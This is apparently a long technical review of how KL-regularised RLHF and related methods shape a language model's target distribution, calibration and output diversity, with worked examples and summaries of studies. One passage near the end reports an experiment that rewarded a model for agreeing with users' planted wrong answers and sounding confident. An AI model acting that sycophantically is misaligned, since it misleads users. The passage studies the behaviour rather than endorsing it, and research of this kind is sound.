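Korbak and colleagues use "modelling" to mean choosing a target distribution, and "inference" to mean producing samples from that distribution or one close to it.

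The exponentiated reward is only one choice of model. If a system must never swear, its developers could take the reference model, set the probability of every text with a swear word to zero, and rescale the rest, keeping their relative probabilities. Developers can also choose the inference method. The variational method is to fine-tune the weights. The sampling method is to leave the reference model unchanged, discard any text that breaks the rule, and draw another.

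Filtering also works for graded rewards, and it suggests a way to distinguish errors in the target from errors in training. If we draw responses from the reference model and keep each one with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, the kept responses are exact samples from π*. If they are as repetitive as the fine-tuned model's output, the repetition comes from the target. If they are more varied, training has missed the target. The test needs few draws when β is large. For example, with rewards of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, β = 0.5 and a reference model that is right 30% of the time, about 39 of every 100 draws are kept. When β is tiny and rewards vary continuously, almost none are.

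There may also be no setting of the weights that expresses π* exactly, in which case the remaining mismatch would be a textbook inference error.

*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) separates the theorem from the stronger "RLHF conditioning hypothesis", which holds that models trained in practice behave like a base model conditioned on evidence. The theorem concerns only the maximiser of the objective, so measurements of real models can refute the hypothesis without refuting the theorem.

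Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that average reward during RLHF rises roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. This pattern was still unexplained when Korbak and colleagues wrote. Exact targets follow the same law if the rewards of the reference model's responses are normally distributed. If their standard deviation is σ, the target for a given β has an average reward σ²/β higher than the reference model's and a KL divergence of σ²/(2β²) from that model, so the gain in reward is σ times the square root of twice the divergence. This is weak support for the Bayesian picture, because the formula compares exact targets at different values of β, while Bai and colleagues followed models through training.

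### Rewards on the wrong scale

Dividing the reward by β raises the likelihood to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, one judgement counts as much as ten independent judgements that all agree. In the example with likelihoods of 0.8 and 0.2, the odds for the first answer are 4 to 1 at β = 1 and about a million to 1 at β = 0.1.

In the terms of the previous section this is tempering, since the prior keeps its power of one. When the reference model gives the candidates equal probability, tempering and cooling have the same effect. GX-Chen and colleagues derive a more general target for developers who also add a bonus for entropy (a measure of how spread out the model's answers are) with weight η:

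π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) × exp(r(y)/(β+η))

A positive η flattens the reference model and weakens the effect of the reward. Cooling the β = 1 posterior to a temperature T is equivalent to keeping β at 1 and setting η to T − 1, which is negative when T is below 1. Developers would therefore get a cold posterior if they kept the ordinary KL penalty and also penalised entropy.

Whether β = 1 is the right setting depends on what the reward measures. Developers usually fit reward models to comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, in which the gap between two rewards equals the log-odds that people prefer one response to the other. If 80% of people prefer response A to response B, A's reward is higher by log 4 ≈ 1.386. On that scale, β = 1 gives the preference its proper weight, and β = 0.1 gives it ten times that weight. The reward still measures what people prefer, so the posterior's probabilities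 can be calibrated for correctness only to the extent that people prefer correct answers.

The rewards from a learned model may not be on the Bradley–Terry scale. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that reward models tend to overfit their comparisons, and that β can then act as a correction, making r/β closer to the true reward than r. If a reward model made every difference between rewards ten times too small, β = 0.1 would restore them. Halving β has the same effect on the target as doubling every reward, so readers can infer little about the strength of the penalty from a published β unless they also know the scale of the rewards.

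With verifiable rewards, β can be read as setting a checker's error rate. If 1 is subtracted from each, rewards of 1 and 0 correspond to a checker that approves every right answer and a fraction exp(−1/β) of wrong ones. That fraction is 13.5% at β = 0.5 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. The heavy tempering that a small β produces is therefore close to correct for a reliable checker, although it distorts preference rewards.

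### How reward gaps become odds

Z appears in the probability of every response, so it cancels from the ratio of any two. GX-Chen and colleagues use this to compare responses directly:

log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β

The reference model's log-odds carry over, and the reward gap divided by β is added to them. Suppose the reference model gives two responses the same probability and one of them has a reward 0.1 higher. The target then favours it by these odds:

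| β | Odds for the response with the higher reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 to 1 |
| 0.001 | about 2.7 × 10⁴³ to 1 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for the KL coefficient. At that value, if two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the target favours the higher-reward response by e¹⁰⁰ to 1, and no user would ever see the other. The gap of 0.1 may be only noise in the reward model, in which case that noise decides which response gets almost all the probability.

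*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) appears to contradict this with a proof that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct, but it shows only that every response with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps a nonzero probability at the optimum, and that probability could be as small as 1 in 10⁴³.

Whole texts are harder to compare because their reference probabilities also differ enormously. If each token has a typical probability of 0.6, a response with 200 extra tokens is about e¹⁰² times less likely, which would cancel the e¹⁰⁰ in the last row. For diversity, it is more useful to group texts by the answer they give and compare the groups. The formula also applies to groups, as long as the texts within each group have the same reward.

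When the better of two responses is rarer under the reference model, β determines which one is more likely in the target. GX-Chen and colleagues simulate a case with rewards of 0.75 and 1, where the worse response has a log-probability of −4.05 under the reference model and the better one has −5.95. The two are equally likely in the target when β is 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. At β = 0.15 the worse response is slightly ahead, and at β = 0.1 the better one leads by 1.8 to 1. At β = 0.01 its lead is about ten billion to one, but the ratio stays within ten to one for any β above 0.06. A developer who wanted both responses would have to keep β in that higher range and accept that poor responses also keep more of their probability. GX-Chen and colleagues instead propose mode-anchored rewards, which adjust the rewards so that good responses are equally likely in the target.

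If two responses have equal rewards, the second term of the formula vanishes and the ratio of their probabilities stays the same as in the reference model, whatever β is. A correct proof that started out 15 times as likely as another correct proof remains 15 times as likely. Lowering β moves probability from wrong answers to right ones, but it doesn't change how likely a rare right answer is relative to a common one.

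"Designed to mode collapse" seems a fair description of the objective when rewards are unequal and β is small, but less so when rewards are equal. GX-Chen and colleagues call a target multimodal only if every high-reward response has a high probability, and a reference model with a 15 to 1 imbalance already fails that standard before reinforcement learning begins. With equal rewards, the objective preserves this imbalance without adding to it, so it cannot explain why a model that starts with several common correct answers ends with one, as nearly every run did when GX-Chen and colleagues trained a model to answer either 1 or 2.

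In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) prove a matching result for a single ideal training step, which multiplies the probabilities of all responses with the same reward by the same number. They attribute the drift seen in practice partly to sampling noise that builds up over many steps.

Total entropy is therefore a poor measure of lost variety under verifiable rewards. If a reference model gives four right answers a probability of 7.5% each and seventy wrong answers 1% each, its entropy is 4.0 (using natural logarithms). The target at β = 0.5 has an entropy of only 2.6, but the four right answers are still equally likely, at 19% each. The entropy falls only because probability moves away from wrong answers.

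### Penalising forward KL instead

Many researchers blame the collapse on the direction of the divergence. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), for example, argues that existing methods are prone to mode collapse because they minimise reverse KL. A natural remedy is to reverse the penalty and maximise

E_q[r(y)] − β × KL(π_ref||q)

GX-Chen and colleagues show that this doesn't have the expected effect. Raising q(y) slightly changes the new objective at the rate r(y) + β π_ref(y)/q(y). At the optimum this rate must be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the result. Calling the common rate Λ and solving for q gives the new target:

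q(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

Λ is the constant, larger than the highest reward, that makes the probabilities sum to one. Responses with equal rewards again keep their reference ratios, so under this penalty a rare right answer also stays rare relative to other responses with the same reward.

In the two-response example, with equal reference probabilities, a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the new formula gives odds of 200 to 1 in favour of the better response, instead of e¹⁰⁰ to 1. The worse response can now occasionally be sampled, but the better one still has 99.5% of the probability. More generally, responses with rewards at least 0.1 below the best together get at most β/0.1 of the probability, which is 1% here.

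Nor does the forward penalty make training follow the gradient of a forward KL divergence. To reduce KL(h||q) for some fixed target h, training would have to raise q(y) at a rate proportional to h(y)/q(y), apart from a constant. Matching that to the rate above requires

h(y) ∝ β π_ref(y) + (r(y) − constant) × q(y)

The right-hand side contains q, so the supposed target would change whenever the model did, except in trivial cases such as a reward that is the same for every response. The target depends on q because only the penalty is averaged over the reference model's responses. The reward is still averaged over the model's own responses, so a good response that the model has stopped producing contributes nothing to the average reward.

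Minimising a true forward KL divergence to π* would mean supervised fine-tuning on samples from π*, which developers normally don't have. Methods such as STaR and RAFT come close by sampling many responses, keeping those with high rewards and training the model to imitate them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret the filtered set as an approximate target. They also cite evidence that some developers have been using a forward KL penalty unintentionally, because a common way of estimating the reverse KL term gives the gradient of the forward KL instead.

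### Preferences counted twice

Xiao and colleagues object to the target on different grounds. They assume a perfect reward model, one that reproduces human preferences exactly under the Bradley–Terry model, and ask whether the best solution reproduces those preferences too. For two responses, the odds in the target are

target odds = reference odds × (human odds)^(1/β)

These equal the human odds for every pair only if β is 1 and the reference model gives all responses the same probability. No useful language model does that, because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish and the reference model keeps the fine-tuned model from producing them. Xiao and colleagues prove that the standard objective therefore doesn't match preferences in general, even with a perfect reward and perfect optimisation. Stopping training early can reduce the bias but not remove it. Replacing the KL penalty with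 another f-divergence doesn't remove it either.

Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B and the reference model already gives them 60% and 40%. The model matches the population perfectly before training. Both sets of odds are 1.5, so the target odds at β = 1 are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, which puts A at 69%. At β = 0.1 they are 1.5 × 1.5¹⁰ = 86.5:

| β | Probability of A in the target |
|---|---|
| 10 | 61% |
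| 1 | 69% |
| 0.5 | 77% |
| 0.1 | 98.9% |

Every finite β pushes the model past the correct answer, because the same preference enters the calculation twice, through the reference model and through the reward. Bayes' rule allows this multiplication only when the new evidence is independent of what went into the prior. If A and B were rival answers to a factual question, 69% would be the right conclusion if the reference model and the human judges had reached their 60% independently, but it would still be 60% if both had learned from the same encyclopedia. Typicality bias, a preference among judges for familiar-sounding text, would cause the same double counting.

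The distortion can also favour the minority's choice. Suppose the reference model gives A 1% and B 99%, while 70% of people prefer A. The target then gives A 2% at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. A β of about 0.16 would give A 70%, but a pair with different odds would need a different β, and developers set one value for all pairs.

Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case preference collapse. The reference model's probability for one response relative to another is then so close to 0 or 1 that the reward can't shift it. To look for such cases, they drew two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B and from OPT-1.3B, a smaller open model from Meta. The reference model's relative probabilities for the pair were mostly near 0 or 1, while the reward model's were spread much more evenly. They suspect that length explains part of this, since a text's probability shrinks with every token. If so, the effect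 on opinions is smaller than the experiment suggests. A model may be far less likely to write one particular paragraph for a view than another against it, and still express the two views equally often overall.

Matching human preferences isn't always the goal. A person who wants one answer to a question generally wants the best one, and sampling a worse answer 40% of the time because 40% of people like it would serve that person poorly. Xiao and colleagues ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer, and they intend their alternative penalty, preference-matching regularisation, for those prompts. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to care about the whole distribution even when users need a single output. The distribution allows people to measure the model's uncertainty, and methods that draw on many samples can beat the single most probable text, which is often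 poor.

The 60/40 example is a more serious problem for calibration than for taste. Imagine many factual questions on which the reference model and the judges always favour the same answer, and that answer is right 60% of the time. The reference model is calibrated, but at β = 0.1 the exact target has 98.9% confidence in these answers. A perfect optimiser would produce this overconfidence even on its training prompts.

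### Verifiable rewards and earned confidence

The calculation comes out differently when the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. If the reference model is right with probability p, and right and wrong answers have rewards of 1 and 0, the target is right with probability

p* = p × exp(1/β) / (p × exp(1/β) + 1 − p)

For p = 0.3 and β = 0.5, exp(1/β) is 7.39 and p* is 2.217/2.917, or 76%. With the same p, p* is 54% at β = 1 and more than 99.9% at β = 0.1.

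Algorithms used in practice may aim at a different target. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1, samples a group of answers, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. When 30% of answers are right, the standard deviation is 0.46, so dividing by it widens the reward gap between right and wrong answers from 1 to 2.18. With β = 0.5, this raises the target success rate for the first round from 76% to 97%. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, shows that over repeated rounds the success rate converges to a fixed point that depends on β and the reference model's success rate, and is always higher than the reference model's success rate.

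Some developers drop the KL penalty, as the Olmo 3 team did for RLVR. The objective then has no unique target, because any distribution over right answers gets the maximum reward, whether it is spread over a hundred of them or concentrated on one. Which right answers the model keeps giving depends on the training process, so it can collapse onto a few of them even though the objective doesn't require it.

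The target's high confidence is justified on the training questions, because the checker scores answers against the truth. Suppose a calibrated reference model is given 100 training questions with two possible answers each. On every question it assigns 70% probability to one answer, and that answer is correct on 70 of the questions. With β = 0.5, the target raises the probability of the correct answer from 70% to 94.5% on those 70 questions and from 30% to 76% on the other 30. The more probable answer is now correct on every question, so the exact target is, if anything, underconfident when it assigns these answers only 76% or 94.5%.

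The reference model's overconfidence can persist in the target. If the reference model gives the right answer a probability of only 0.1%, the target at β = 0.5 gives it 0.7%, which leaves 99.3% on wrong answers. But with a reliable checker, moving to the target never increases the total probability of wrong answers on a training question, so any new overconfidence at the optimum must come from questions outside the training set.

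On a new question there is no checker, so the network can only apply what it learned. If it learned to solve problems better, its accuracy rises along with its confidence. But it might have learned mainly to put more probability on its favourite answer. In that case, adding the same 2 to the favourite's log-odds on 100 new questions would raise its confidence from 70% to 94.5%, but the favourite would still be right on 70 of them, a gap of 24.5 percentage points. The basic correctness reward doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of learning on the training questions, since both raise the probability of right answers whenever the favourite is right. Korbak suggests that uncertainty estimates that track a model's errors might require feedback on sets of responses rather than on individual responses.

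## How well calibrated are models before and after fine-tuning?

In preference training with a small β, the target can be overconfident even on the training questions. When a reliable checker provides the reward instead, the target's confidence on those questions is justified. Researchers can see how real models behave by comparing confidence with accuracy before and after training. The results depend heavily on how confidence is measured, and expected calibration error (ECE) can fall simply because a model gets more answers right.

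### Three ways to measure confidence

Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and the model would write "Canberra" with probability 0.5, "The capital is Canberra" with probability 0.3 and "Sydney" with probability 0.2.

- The answer-token probability of the likeliest response is 0.5.
- If we draw many samples and group those with the same meaning, about 80% agree on Canberra.
- If we ask the model how sure it is, it may reply "99%".

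If the model is right on 80% of such questions, its token probability is underconfident, its agreement is calibrated and its stated confidence is overconfident.

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording. Researchers read the model's probability for each answer letter and rescale these probabilities to sum to one. If a model gives 0.3 to B, 0.1 to the other letters together and 0.6 to starting a sentence, its confidence in B is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Most comparisons of base and fine-tuned models use multiple-choice questions, so they provide little evidence about free-form answers. To measure confidence in those answers, some researchers ask the model whether its own answer is correct and read the probability of "Yes". This measures the model's judgement of an answer, which can differ from its probability of giving that answer.

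Results from different measures of confidence can't be pooled. Before any further training, Qwen3-8B had an average ECE of 0.311 on five mathematics benchmarks when Ma and colleagues used token probabilities, and 0.435 when they asked the model for its confidence. If two papers reported these figures for two different models, each using a different method, readers might mistake the effect of the method for a difference between the models.

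### GPT-4 and the temperature repair

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) has the best-known comparison, which plots GPT-4's confidence in its answers against their accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. The pre-trained model's confidence closely matched its accuracy, but the match was clearly worse after RLHF. A change in accuracy probably doesn't explain this, because the two versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice exams that OpenAI gave them. The report gives no details of the training method, so nobody outside OpenAI can relate the result to a value of β.

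A year earlier, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. The largest base models were well calibrated on many multiple-choice tests, provided the prompt listed the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made calibration much worse. Calibration in base models therefore depends on the format of the question as well as on training.

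Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on RLHF versions of these models, which looked very badly calibrated. Dividing the logarithms of their probabilities by a temperature of 2.5, then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1, largely fixed the problem on three tests. With two options at 99% and 1%, for example, this reduces the log-odds from 4.60 to 1.84, so the 99% becomes 86%. Accuracy doesn't change because the options stay in the same order.

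This repair would work perfectly if RLHF had raised the base model's probabilities to the power 2.5, as in a cold posterior. In theory, this could happen if the judges' preferences matched the reference model's odds on every question. The exact target would then raise those odds to the power 1 + 1/β, which is 2.5 when β = 2/3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. But the judges are unlikely to match the model that closely, and other kinds of sharpening can look much the same on a calibration plot.

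Kadavath and colleagues warned that heavier reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct, and later results on open models partly support this warning.

### Open models after preference training

In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) measured the probabilities that four open models gave to answer letters. They used 2,000 questions from MMLU and medical and science exams, and another 2,000 from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

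| Model | ECE, mixed exams | Accuracy, mixed exams | ECE, ARC-Challenge | Accuracy, ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 62.3% | 0.121 | 78.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 43.4% | 0.085 | 52.3% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 62.1% | 0.133 | 66.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 63.3% | 0.132 | 75.7% |

If all of Tulu's error on the mixed exams was overconfidence, it averaged about 82% confidence while getting 62% of the questions right.

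Xiao and colleagues chose these four models because they were poorly calibrated, so the figures don't describe a typical chat model. They left out Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B partly because it was fairly well calibrated. Their only evidence about separate training stages is a plot of the pre-trained, SFT and DPO versions of Tulu. Nakkiran and colleagues also compared base, SFT and DPO models, and their results are mainly relevant to rival explanations.

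Fitting a temperature removed 42% to 60% of the four models' ECE on the mixed exams, leaving an ECE of 0.060 to 0.113. Uniform sharpening therefore accounts for roughly half of the miscalibration, much less than in the Anthropic experiment.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to preference collapse, which some of them described in an earlier paper. The collapse might start with DPO's loss, which for one comparison is −log σ(βm), where m is the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of the chosen response over the rejected one, and σ converts log-odds into a probability. Suppose ten people compare responses A and B, and seven choose A. The average loss is lowest when σ(βm) = 0.7, which means m = 0.847/β in favour of A. At β = 0.1, m is 8.5, and the odds for A grow about 4,800-fold even though three of the ten people chose B. If the data contain only one person's choice,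 the loss keeps falling however large m gets.

According to Xiao and colleagues, a model's tendency to strongly favour one response carries over from the pairs it was trained on to new pairs and to multiple-choice questions. On these questions, the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter, whether or not that letter is right.

The first half of this argument follows from the mathematics. The step from comparing whole responses to choosing letters is a conjecture, and the main evidence for it is the overconfidence it is supposed to explain. A stronger test would check whether models with more severe preference collapse are also worse calibrated when choosing letters.

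Vicuna is an awkward case for the argument. The paper classifies it as an RLHF model, but the appendix describes it as Llama 2 fine-tuned on about 125,000 conversations that users shared. That training uses no preference pairs, yet Vicuna's ECE was 0.142. Either imitating conversations can also damage calibration, or Llama 2 was already poorly calibrated on these questions.

### The same data with three training methods

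Comparing finished models mixes the effects of different data, objectives and starting points. *Know When You're Wrong* avoids much of this by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on examples from the same seven benchmarks, for 1,600 steps each. SFT trained the model to imitate correct answers. GRPO used a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with a KL coefficient of 0.001. DPO trained the model to prefer correct answers to wrong or empty ones, with β = 0.05.

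The starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so this tests the effect of further training. All three methods lowered average ECE, from 0.163 to 0.034 with SFT, 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO. This seems to contradict the claim that reinforcement learning causes overconfidence.

The paper attributes the fall under GRPO and DPO to better accuracy. Its results for separate confidence bins make it possible to check this. On the four classification tasks, almost all of the starting model's error was overconfidence, so its ECE was about equal to average confidence minus accuracy. Averaging over the four tasks gives:

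| | Average confidence | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 98.5% | 82.0% | 0.165 |
| After SFT | 88.2% | 88.7% | 0.022 |
| After GRPO | 99.4% | 85.5% | 0.139 |
| After DPO | 99.4% | 87.5% | 0.120 |

GRPO and DPO both made the model slightly more confident. ECE fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence did. Confidence started at 98.5% and had little room to rise, so the experiment can't show how much overconfidence these methods would add to a calibrated model.

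SFT raised accuracy by 6.7 percentage points and lowered average confidence by 10.3, so the accuracy gain explains less than half of the improvement in calibration. Confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across all seven tasks, AUROC rose from 0.806 to 0.879 with SFT, stayed at about 0.81 with GRPO and fell to 0.785 with DPO.

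This SFT was close to direct training for calibration. The researchers trained the model on correct labels for the benchmarks they later tested it on, and trained it to judge a mixture of its own right and wrong solutions. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, so it rewards honest probabilities on such data. Ordinary SFT on example conversations gives the model no comparable information about when it is wrong.

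### Confidence that jumps from zero to one

The results on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, were quite different. The model writes a free-form answer, and its confidence is the probability it gives to "Yes" when asked whether that answer is correct. After GRPO, average confidence was 49.7% and accuracy was 54.4%, so the model was slightly underconfident overall. Its ECE was still 0.191, because nearly every answer had a confidence close to 0 or 1.

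*Know When You're Wrong* sorts the answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In the fifth group, average confidence was 1%, but 44% of the answers were right. In the sixth, average confidence was 96%, but 67% were right.

The reward predicts a jump of this kind. The researchers also used GRPO to train the model's judgements of its own answers, with a reward of 1 for a correct judgement. Take a group of questions that the model can't tell apart, and suppose a fraction p of its answers to them are correct. Judging "Yes" then has an average reward of p, and judging "No" has an average reward of 1 − p. Putting these averages into the formula for the exact target gives

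log-odds of "Yes" = reference log-odds + (2p − 1)/β

At β = 0.001, the last term is −120 when p is 0.44 and +340 when p is 0.67. The exact target therefore puts almost all its probability on one answer in both cases, switching from "No" to "Yes" near p = 0.5. A much larger β would make the target better calibrated. With even reference odds and β = 0.5, the target gives "Yes" a probability of 66% when p is 0.67, and 83% when p is 0.9.

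Before this training, the jump came where between 24% and 34% of answers were right. GRPO moved it to between 44% and 67%, which includes the predicted 50%. When documents accompanied the questions, the jump after GRPO came between 53% and 77%, slightly higher than predicted. DPO also moved the jump towards 50%.

I think this is the clearest sign in these measurements of an objective whose exact solution is too narrow, since better optimisation would make the jump sharper. But maximising the reward without a KL penalty would produce the same jump at 50%, so it isn't specific evidence for the Bayesian interpretation.

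### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

Ma and colleagues first tested several existing models on problems from the AMC, an American school mathematics competition. Every model had an ECE above 0.3. They then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tested it on five mathematics benchmarks, using both token probabilities and stated confidence:

| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
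| Token probability, after | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated confidence, before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated confidence, after | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Positive calibration error (PCE) is meant to measure overconfidence by counting only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Reinforcement learning raised PCE for token probabilities from 0.312 to 0.362, as described at the start, but lowered it for stated confidence.

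PCE is a part of ECE under the printed formula, so it can't be larger, but the reported values after training are 0.362 for PCE and 0.248 for ECE. The researchers may have divided by the number of answers in the overconfident bins instead of the total number, in which case PCE would measure how large the overconfidence is where it occurs. The text also presents 0.312 and 0.362 as results for the 2024 AIME, but in the main table they are averages over the five benchmarks, and the AIME values are 0.431 and 0.505.

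When confidence was measured by token probabilities, accuracy rose by more than ECE fell on all five benchmarks after fine-tuning. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy rose by 15 percentage points and ECE fell by 9. If the calibration errors were all overconfidence, average confidence must have risen by about 6 points. ECE alone doesn't show this rise because accuracy rose by more.

In a separate experiment on programming, confidence seems to have changed less. On LiveCodeBench v5, accuracy rose by 9.2 points and ECE fell by 8.9. On HumanEval+, an easier test, ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.083 even though accuracy improved from 90.2% to 94.4%.

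AUROC fell on mathematics for both kinds of confidence. After training, the model's stated confidence distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones barely better than chance.

Part of the apparent overconfidence may come from how the researchers computed token probabilities. Their formula multiplies the probabilities of all tokens in a response. A 500-token solution would need an average of about 0.99996 per token to reach a confidence of 0.98, so the reported values probably cover only the final answer or are averages per token. An average per token can be high because most words in a solution are predictable, even if the answer is wrong. But stated confidence doesn't have this problem, and its ECE was even higher.

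Ma and colleagues argue that overconfidence follows from the objective. Without an entropy term, every optimal solution gives wrong responses zero probability on the training questions. A network that carries this certainty over to similar new questions will be overconfident whenever it gets them wrong. Ma and colleagues state that every optimal solution puts all its probability on a single correct response, which is too strong because any distribution over correct responses is equally good.

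### Results that point the other way

Not every comparison finds that fine-tuning harms calibration. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of seven open models on tests of knowledge and common sense. The tuned version had a lower ECE in several cases, including OLMo-7B and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most likely continuation of a passage, and Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU.

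ECE measures only how well calibrated the confidence in the chosen answer is, while static calibration error (SCE) covers the probabilities of all the options. A model can give its chosen answers the right confidence and still divide the remaining probability badly among the others. In the cases where ECE had improved, SCE rose or hardly changed.

The results also depended on how Oh and Hwang extracted confidence. When they scored each option by the least likely token in its text, SCE on two tests fell by about 6% for Mistral-7B and by 1% to 3% for Llama-3-8B. When they used the probabilities of the answer letters, SCE rose for every model on every test.

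Oh and Hwang conclude that fine-tuning consistently harms calibration under stricter analysis. Letter probabilities have the advantage that options with similar wording don't interfere with one another. But ECE fell after fine-tuning in several cases, and one of their three ways of extracting confidence gave exceptions even for SCE. ECE also matters to anyone who wants to know whether the chosen answer is right. I think fine-tuning usually harms the calibration of letter probabilities, and its effect on other measures varies.

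The harm was also consistently larger for some models than for others. With letter probabilities, OLMo-7B had the largest increase in SCE on every test and Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model had the smallest. Oh and Hwang suspect that differences in fine-tuning data and algorithms are responsible, since the architectures are similar. But the models also differ in size.

Cataneo (2026), in *Resisting Correction*, found a much larger improvement on school mathematics, from an ECE of 0.65 for the base version of Llama-3.2-3B to 0.28 for the instruction-tuned version. However, the paper does not report the accuracies or the kind of confidence used to calculate these figures.

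Finished models also differ greatly in calibration when measured the same way. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Google's Gemma-3-12B had an average ECE of 0.172 on the four classification tasks, while the open Chinese model GLM-4-9B had 0.041. Their accuracies were 82% and 85%, so accuracy explains little of the gap. If the GLM-4 model was a chat version, modern fine-tuning doesn't always ruin the calibration of letter probabilities.

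Even a reward designed to encourage false confidence may have little effect on calibration. Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, trained Qwen3-8B to be sycophantic by giving it a reward of +1 for agreeing with a user's planted wrong answer and −1 for contradicting it, with up to 0.5 extra for confident-sounding words. After 750 steps with β = 0.1, ECE on 1,000 MMLU questions was 0.103, compared with 0.097 before training. If the training had no effect, a difference this large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. The "calibration collapse" in the title therefore did not happen in this experiment.

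One reason may be that the training was too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted error in two of three sampled prompts, and Sahoo suggests that earlier instruction tuning had made it resistant. The test also measured letter probabilities, while part of the reward was for confident wording, so the model's stated confidence could have become much worse calibrated without affecting this result.

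### The effect of β

The most direct test of the target-distribution account would be to train the same model several times with the same reward, changing only β, and measure calibration each time. A search found no such study. Comparing β across the studies above doesn't help, because they also differ in their rewards, data, length of training and starting models.

Researchers have varied β for other purposes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested values from 0.1 down to 0.002 in an online version of DPO, which collects new responses from the model during training. It measured success by Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses against other models. Smaller values generally did better, and the peak rating rose from about 380 at β = 0.1 to 1,122 at β = 0.002. A developer who looked only at these ratings would choose the smallest β, the value for which the theory predicts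 the narrowest target.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) varied β in PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. Overall performance dropped sharply as β shrank with a reward model of 13 billion parameters, but held up better with one of 70 billion. The lowest β gave the best score on one test, in which GPT-4 judged the responses, while results on school mathematics got worse. A calibration experiment would therefore have to report accuracy too, because if accuracy falls at a small β, ECE can rise even though the model's confidence hasn't changed.

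Ideally, researchers would run the experiment once with preference rewards and once with a reliable checker, because the theory predicts that lowering β adds overconfidence on the training prompts only with preference rewards. Starting from a well-calibrated base model would also avoid the ceiling on confidence in the Qwen3-4B experiment.

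## How much diversity do models lose, and at which stage?

Most calibration tests use questions with one right answer, but diversity matters most when a task has many good answers, such as writing a story or a proof. Researchers measure diversity in several ways, which can give conflicting results.

### Four ways to measure diversity

- **Distinct word sequences.** Count the different runs of one to five words in a set of answers, then adjust for length. This captures variety of wording.
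- **Distance between embeddings.** An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The measure is one minus the average similarity between pairs of answers, so 0 means they are all alike.
- **Number of functionally different answers.** A person or a model groups the answers that express the same idea or solve the problem in the same way, and the groups are what count.
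- **Entropy over a known answer set.** If every allowed answer can be listed, as with survey options or dice rolls, the frequencies show how evenly the model spreads its answers.

Suppose two models each write four metaphors about time. Model A writes "Time is a river", "Hours flow like water", "Years stream past us" and "Our days drift downstream". Model B writes "Time is a river", "Time is a thief", "Time is a healer" and "Time is a judge".

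| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct pairs of adjacent words | 12 of 12 | 6 of 12 |
| Different ideas | 1 | 4 |
| Entropy over ideas | 0 | 1.39 |

Model A has more varied wording but fewer ideas than Model B. Measures of wording and ideas also conflict in real models. Karouzos and colleagues found that on story prompts, Olmo 3's word-sequence score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model (which reasons before answering), while its embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

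### Repetition within a model and similarity between models

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar a model's answers are to each other and, separately, how similar they are to other models' answers. The two can differ because models that each repeat themselves may repeat different ideas, so a user who asks several models would still get variety. They took 100 open-ended requests from chatbot users and drew 50 answers to each from 25 models. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They didn't compare training stages, so these figures don't show how much of the similarity comes from fine-tuning.

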